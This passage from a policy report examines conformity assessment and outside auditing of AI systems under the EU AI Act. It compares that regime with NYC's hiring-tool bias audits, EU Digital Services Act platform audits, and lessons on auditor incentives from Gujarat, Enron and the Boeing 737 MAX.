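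Most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards organisations missed both dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated by its research service on October 21, 2026, one standard had been published, on quality management systems for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute, because that standard does not carry a presumption of conformity.

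The delay in harmonised standards limits self-assessment for biometrics. Providers can choose it only if they fully apply those standards or common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can adopt. Without either, they have to use a notified body. Similarly, manufacturers of products in Section A can skip outside assessment only if they also apply standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amount of outside assessment could therefore fall when the remaining standards arrive.

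### The timetable after the omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on August 2, 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

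Assessors are also in short supply. A notified body needs approval from a national authority, which then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Only bodies notified in this way may carry out third-party assessments under the Act, according to *Notification*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The omnibus makes a temporary exception for bodies already approved under the product laws in Section A. They may assess AI in products covered by those laws if they have passed certain checks on their independence and competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The official count of bodies approved under the AI Act is in the Commission's NANDO database and changes as countries add and remove bodies.

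A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without ever having been assessed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For other systems, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements big enough to end it.

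### Substantial modification and systems that keep learning

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The hiring company would alter its model's intended purpose if it began using the model to choose employees for redundancy. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count too, if the company had not planned for it and the new model handled some résumés worse.

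The Act lets providers describe future changes in advance, so that systems that continue to learn after sale do not need constant reassessment. Changes are not substantial modifications if the technical file sets out how the system and its performance may change and the original assessment covers those changes. For example, the hiring company might plan to retrain its model every month on recruiters' decisions, repeat a fixed set of tests, and reject any version that performs too badly.

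The wording of the plan matters a great deal. Suppose the original model puts 90% of the recruiters' shortlist in its top 20, and the plan allows each update to lose up to one percentage point from the previous version. After 12 updates the figure could be 78%, although no single update broke the limit. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would prevent this. A notified body could insist on this rule before it issued a certificate. Under Annex VI, the company itself would write the plan, approve it, and later decide whether a change fell within it.

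A customer can also make a substantial modification, and then becomes the provider, with all a provider's duties. The original provider must supply documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer who adapts a general document-sorting tool to rank job applicants could therefore have to assess the system without the original provider's help.

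It is still uncertain what counts as a substantial modification. In its omnibus proposal, the European Commission listed guidelines on the subject among those it was still preparing.

### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The language model inside the hiring tool does not go through either procedure. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers must test the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply.

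The code's chapter on safety and security goes further than the Act on outside evaluation. Developers who sign it agree to have independent, suitably qualified evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but they then have to allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, they should give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

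These terms could produce outside reviews similar to those METR has done for Anthropic, but the developer still chooses the main evaluator, and nobody issues a certificate. Signing the code also does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards can create one, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

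Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will presumably have to rely heavily on evidence from developers and the evaluators they hire.

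### The PIP breast implants

The AI Act's use of notified bodies comes from EU product law, which has long relied on them. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP's documents described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

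PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification company. It audited PIP's quality system and examined the design file for the implants. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), it made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French regulator discovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing.

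Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their duties. The court also held that notified bodies are meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from one.

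National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

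The case shows that a notified body can do most of what the law requires and still certify a dangerous product. TÜV Rheinland saw a quality system and a file, but patients received a different product from the one described in the file. An AI provider could deceive its assessor more easily, by submitting one version of a model and selling another, unless the assessor compared the two as an AAL-2 auditor would.

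The EU tightened its rules for medical devices after the scandal. Since 2021, notified bodies have had to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and to test samples or check production. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but does not require unannounced visits. Most providers of Annex III systems will receive no visits from a notified body, announced or unannounced.

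### Whether to require more outside assessment

The Commission could extend Annex VII to the other seven areas without a new law from Parliament, although Parliament or the member states could object. Under the Act, it must first consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Hiring shows why outside assessment might be worthwhile. A rejected applicant cannot see how a model ranked them, compare that ranking with other people's or inspect the technical file, and may not know that a model was involved. Employers often cannot judge the model either. If the provider has tested only typed résumés, an outside assessor is more likely to notice than the people who chose the test.

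Cost is the most obvious objection. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day, this would pay for two to five days' work, which is not long to examine training data and run independent tests. A thorough assessment would cost much more, and a small company would have to spread that cost over far fewer sales than a large one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly allow more time to comply.

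Assessors are also scarce, and experience with medical devices suggests this could cause serious delays. When the EU tightened its device rules, there were too few notified bodies to recertify existing products in time. In 2023 it postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 because hospitals risked losing devices they needed. Hiring tools are less urgent than heart valves, but a long queue could still keep a safer new model off the market while employers kept using an old one.

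According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but most Annex III systems pose different risks, so providers should be allowed to assess their own systems and outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase". This is a reasonable argument for starting slowly, but a less convincing one for a permanent arrangement, because notified bodies will not gain much experience of hiring or credit systems if nobody asks them to assess any. The Commission could begin with a narrow group, such as hiring tools that rank very large numbers of applicants, and extend the requirement as assessors learn the work.

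## What happened where the law already required audits

Two laws offer some of the best evidence so far on what happens when audits are mandatory. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited yearly by an outsider before using them, whereas most providers of hiring tools will assess themselves under the EU AI Act. The EU does require yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in 2024.

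### Who has to comply in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless they ensure it has had a bias audit and give applicants the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). They need a new audit every year and must publish a summary of the results on their websites. The department enforces the law and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

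The duty falls on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The company that ranks job applicants would therefore not need an audit, but a New York employer using its rankings might. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

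An employer whose recruiters read only the first 20 names could argue that the ranking was a starting point and that interviews decided who was hired, but the ranking alone ruled out the applicant in 21st place. The employer is the first to judge which description is right, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement. Two employers could use the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit.

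Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool rejected every woman could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer would very probably be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### How to work out the impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go through to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

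impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it.

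A gap of this size could easily be chance. The tool selects 35% of applicants overall. If it treated men and women alike, the difference in selection rates between 100 men and 100 women would typically vary by about √(0.35 × 0.65 × 2/100), or 6.7 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is only 1.5 times that variation, and statisticians usually look for about twice. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the typical variation shrinks to 2.1 points, and a 10-point gap is 4.7 times that.

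| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | About 14% |
| 1,000 of each | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | About 3 in a million |
| 10,000 of each | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

The tool in the last row satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet it selects 400 fewer women than men, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The tool in the first row breaks the rule, but there is too little data to support any conclusion. A reader needs the number of applicants as well as the ratio to tell these cases apart.

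New York's auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. They do not have to examine age or disability, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exclusion avoids ratios based on very few people, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

### What the ratio leaves out

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median, the middle score of all the applicants. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if recruiters read only the top 20 applications, and 16 are from men and four from women, women are only a quarter as likely as men to reach a recruiter. The impact ratio doesn't reflect this gap because it is calculated at the median rather than at the employer's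 cutoff.

The ratio also doesn't show how large the gap is. It is 0.75 whether a tool selects 4% of men and 3% of women or 40% of men and 30% of women, but the gap affects one woman in 100 in the first case and ten in the second. It doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people either, which Webster had to test separately.

A more practical problem is that many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 New York bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of these, the auditor lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

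Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 25 applicants did not give their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for women would be 36 ÷ 125, or 28.8%, and the ratio 0.72. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 61 ÷ 125, or 48.8%, and the ratio 1.22. The published ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with either a clear disadvantage or a clear advantage for women.

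Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the extreme case, in which every unknown applicant belongs to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, it fell to 28%.

### How many employers published an audit

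Late in 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

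The researchers took their sample mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. They also added employers with known audits to the list they sampled from, which may have inflated the share.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no automated tool, may use one that the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They wrote to the employers to check for anything the students had missed, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

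Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audits and found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the public record of earlier results.

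At least 96% of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were above 0.8 (their own counts differ slightly), but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. Both findings can be right because a single audit contains many ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one such ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real audits vary in length and their ratios are not independent, so the close match to 53% is partly luck. The calculation still suggests that one low ratio for a small group is weak evidence of bias, especially if the audit reports dozens of others.

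Some audits contain no evidence about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few past applications, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined were based on such data. In some of these, the auditor had invented applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random numbers tend to produce similar results for every group, whatever the hiring tool does. Other employers relied on pooled data from several users of the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

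### What the auditors found difficult

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. Several blamed its narrow definition of a hiring tool, which software vendors and large employers had lobbied for.

Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law requires the employer to arrange the audit but does not require the vendor, who often holds the records, to share them. Some vendors cited commercial secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data they needed.

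Even willing clients sometimes lacked the right information. Some had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. The city's rules forbid auditors from guessing these traits, but interviewees said some auditors did so anyway, often from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were men because half the population is male.

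The rules also leave auditors a great deal of choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an audit can exclude some past data, such as data from particular periods, as long as it discloses the choice. The auditor also has to decide how to examine the tool and interpret the evidence. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results".

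Several auditors said that the law had prompted clients to improve their data, document their AI systems or discuss for the first time how they used them. These benefits are plausible, but the auditors sell the audits that the law requires, and none of the benefits shows that hiring became fairer.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city relied mostly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.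 (They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits itself.)

The department received very few complaints. Even apart from the helpline, this is not surprising, because rejected applicants often don't know that a tool was used, let alone that its audit is missing or defective.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the published summaries. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

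The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But researchers had already found that all 32 companies reviewed had published audits, so the review could not show how many other companies should have published one and had not.

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to direct complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department could do so.

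Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

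Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

### Why so few audits appeared

The main reason is probably that employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. This explanation fits the 26 replies that Wright and colleagues received, although the sample is small and employers had an obvious reason to give that answer. Employers' freedom to decide also makes enforcement harder. Even a determined inspector would have to establish how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, which depends on habits that may leave no record.

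Employers who read the definition in their own favour had little reason to expect a challenge, because enforcement was weak. By 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the Comptroller's office later described such actions as rare.

Missing data explains the poor quality of many audits better than it explains their small number. A vendor's refusal to share records could delay or prevent an audit, but the employers who told Wright and colleagues that the law did not apply to them were giving a reason unrelated to data.

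Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some employers had paid for audits and then hidden them, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have an incentive to hide poor results, because a single continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

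Other employers seem to have avoided the law by no longer using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the tools treat them, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

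The EU's Digital Services Act leaves much less doubt about who needs an audit. The European Commission names the "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services due to publish a second-round report had done so. The clear list is not the only reason for this high rate, since the platforms are also few, rich and closely watched, but it removes the excuse that most employers gave in New York.

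These audits cover much more than AI. Auditors check how a platform handles reports of illegal content, labels advertisements and explains its terms. They also examine the recommender systems that choose what each user sees, and the platform's efforts to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or declines to give one. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

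| Result | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive overall opinion with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall opinion | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

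Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, perhaps because it includes the two services without an overall opinion. On either count, auditors paid by the platforms were willing to report failures. But the overall opinion is not very informative, because a platform that met most of its obligations could receive the same negative opinion as one that failed many.

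### When auditors declined to give an opinion

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on how the platforms had handled systemic risks, although these were among the platforms that most needed an independent opinion. The Commission was already investigating all four. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion in such cases, because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

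X, formerly Twitter, had a different auditor, FTI Consulting, which gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating the company. FTI found that X had not properly assessed the effects of its recommender systems, moderation and advertising. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not give FTI that assessment.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. The law allows platforms to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence, but in this case FTI's critical opinion was followed by one from BDO that gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

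Such changes make the trend in the table look better than it is, because its percentages for single obligations appear to exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor examines 100 obligations and finds that a platform fails ten. A year later nothing has changed, but the auditor declines to conclude on six of the ten. The negative share falls from 10% to about 4% (four out of 94). KPMG found no negative opinions on single obligations in X's second report, yet BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

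### What improved in the second round

Some of the improvement is probably real. In the second round, auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems, although they still wanted platforms to explain better how these systems weigh different factors. Results for transparency reports and manipulative design also improved. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the process works, but its analysis also includes many unfavorable findings.

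Audit results for content moderation got worse in the second round. In 43% of that round's reports, the auditor gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly about a moderation decision and how they can challenge it. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform. Four services were new to the audits, so the two rounds did not cover exactly the same group.

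Auditors found it much harder to judge systemic risks than to check whether a notice had gone out on time. Albert found that they mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a response. A platform must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether a particular feature should have had an assessment. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law, and notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks themselves.

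*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about their practices. A platform's statistics on the posts it removes could therefore be audited without becoming much more reliable.

Under the European Commission's rules, these audits are one of several sources of information for regulators, so even a fully positive report does not settle whether a platform has obeyed the law. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by the time of the second-round analysis. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, basing the decision on its own legal findings.

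## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so X was free to replace the auditor that had criticised it. New York employers also hire their own bias auditors, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, would call all of these assessors second parties, because they reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review. They admit that the line is often blurred in practice, but their definition highlights the difficulty with hired auditors, who are supposed to be independent of companies whose money they need.

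### How companies shop for a lenient auditor

A company can get a favourable report from an honest auditor by shopping around. Suppose a hiring tool is a borderline case, and each honest auditor has a 30% chance of passing it. A company that sounds out five auditors before hiring one has an 83% chance of finding at least one who would pass the tool (1 − 0.7⁵). The public sees the favourable report but never learns that other auditors would have refused to give one. Over time, lenient auditors also win more work, and strict ones have to relax their standards or leave the business.

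Some auditors go further and write what they know to be false. Roughly speaking, this pays when

*V* > *q* × *L*

where *V* is what the auditor would lose by displeasing the client, *q* is the chance that somebody discovers the false report, and *L* is the cost to the auditor if they do. An auditor who expects $800,000 in future profit from a client, and would lose $10 million if exposed, gains from lying unless the chance of exposure is above 8%.

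Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite evidence that the amount of business an assessor has at stake affects its judgment. Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

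Some of this bias is unintentional. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, heavier penalties will do little to correct the judgment of honest auditors who have come to share their client's view.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether anyone can fix this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have needed a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, though the scheme had safeguards that looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, had to renew their certification every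 two years, and could lose it for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

Among factories that reported a payment, the average was about $480. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years:

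- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

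Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the recheckers to a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: particulates just below the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: particulates just below the legal limit | 39% | 14% |
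| Old rules: all pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% |
| New rules: all pollutants within the limit | 67% | 62% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The last two rows follow from the study's regression estimates.)

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention there than suspiciously low ones. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

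Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets, they found that the firm reported more truthfully under the reformed rules, which gave it less to gain from lying. The reform had therefore not simply attracted better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report because Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment.

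Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would do less good if auditors could still win contracts by being known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

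In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it put these changes into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped pay for the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also dates the random assignment to 2015.

Rechecking would carry over to AI best where two people can measure the same thing and should get nearly the same answer. A second team could rerun a bias audit on the same data and compare the impact ratios. It would have much more trouble judging whether an auditor had been too generous about a company's risk assessment, since two honest experts might disagree. The regulator's willingness to punish also matters. More accurate audits would probably have changed little in New York, where the city almost never acted on them.

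### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Soon afterwards Andersen took one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters because Enron had complained about his objections.

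A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an American group that campaigns for AI legislation, cites this collapse as a reason to trust auditors who put their reputations at stake. But the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. One likely reason is that the partners in Houston depended on Enron's fees, while the loss of reputation fell on tens of thousands of colleagues who had never worked for Enron.

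Before the Enron scandal, the large accounting firms checked one another. Deloitte finished reviewing Andersen around the time of Enron's bankruptcy and approved its quality controls. Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or expel them. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor.

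The audited company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not do so.

The PCAOB's inspections suggest that even a supervised profession often does poor work. In 2023, its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms. Such a deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, and the inspectors look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Nobody collected comparable figures before 2002, so it is hard to tell how much the reforms improved audits, but they did give the public a way to find out about these deficiencies.

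### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify new aircraft, delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees. They checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On two aircraft that sensor failed, and MCAS repeatedly forced them into dives, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

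The US House transportation committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of problems but not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. Boeing engineers had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the change.

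The FAA had a serious argument for delegation. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also understood the aircraft better than most government inspectors could. Congress kept delegation but changed the rules in 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.

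AI regulators will face the same choice, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Under the EU AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider's employees check compliance without acting on a regulator's behalf.

### Other ways to pay for AI audits

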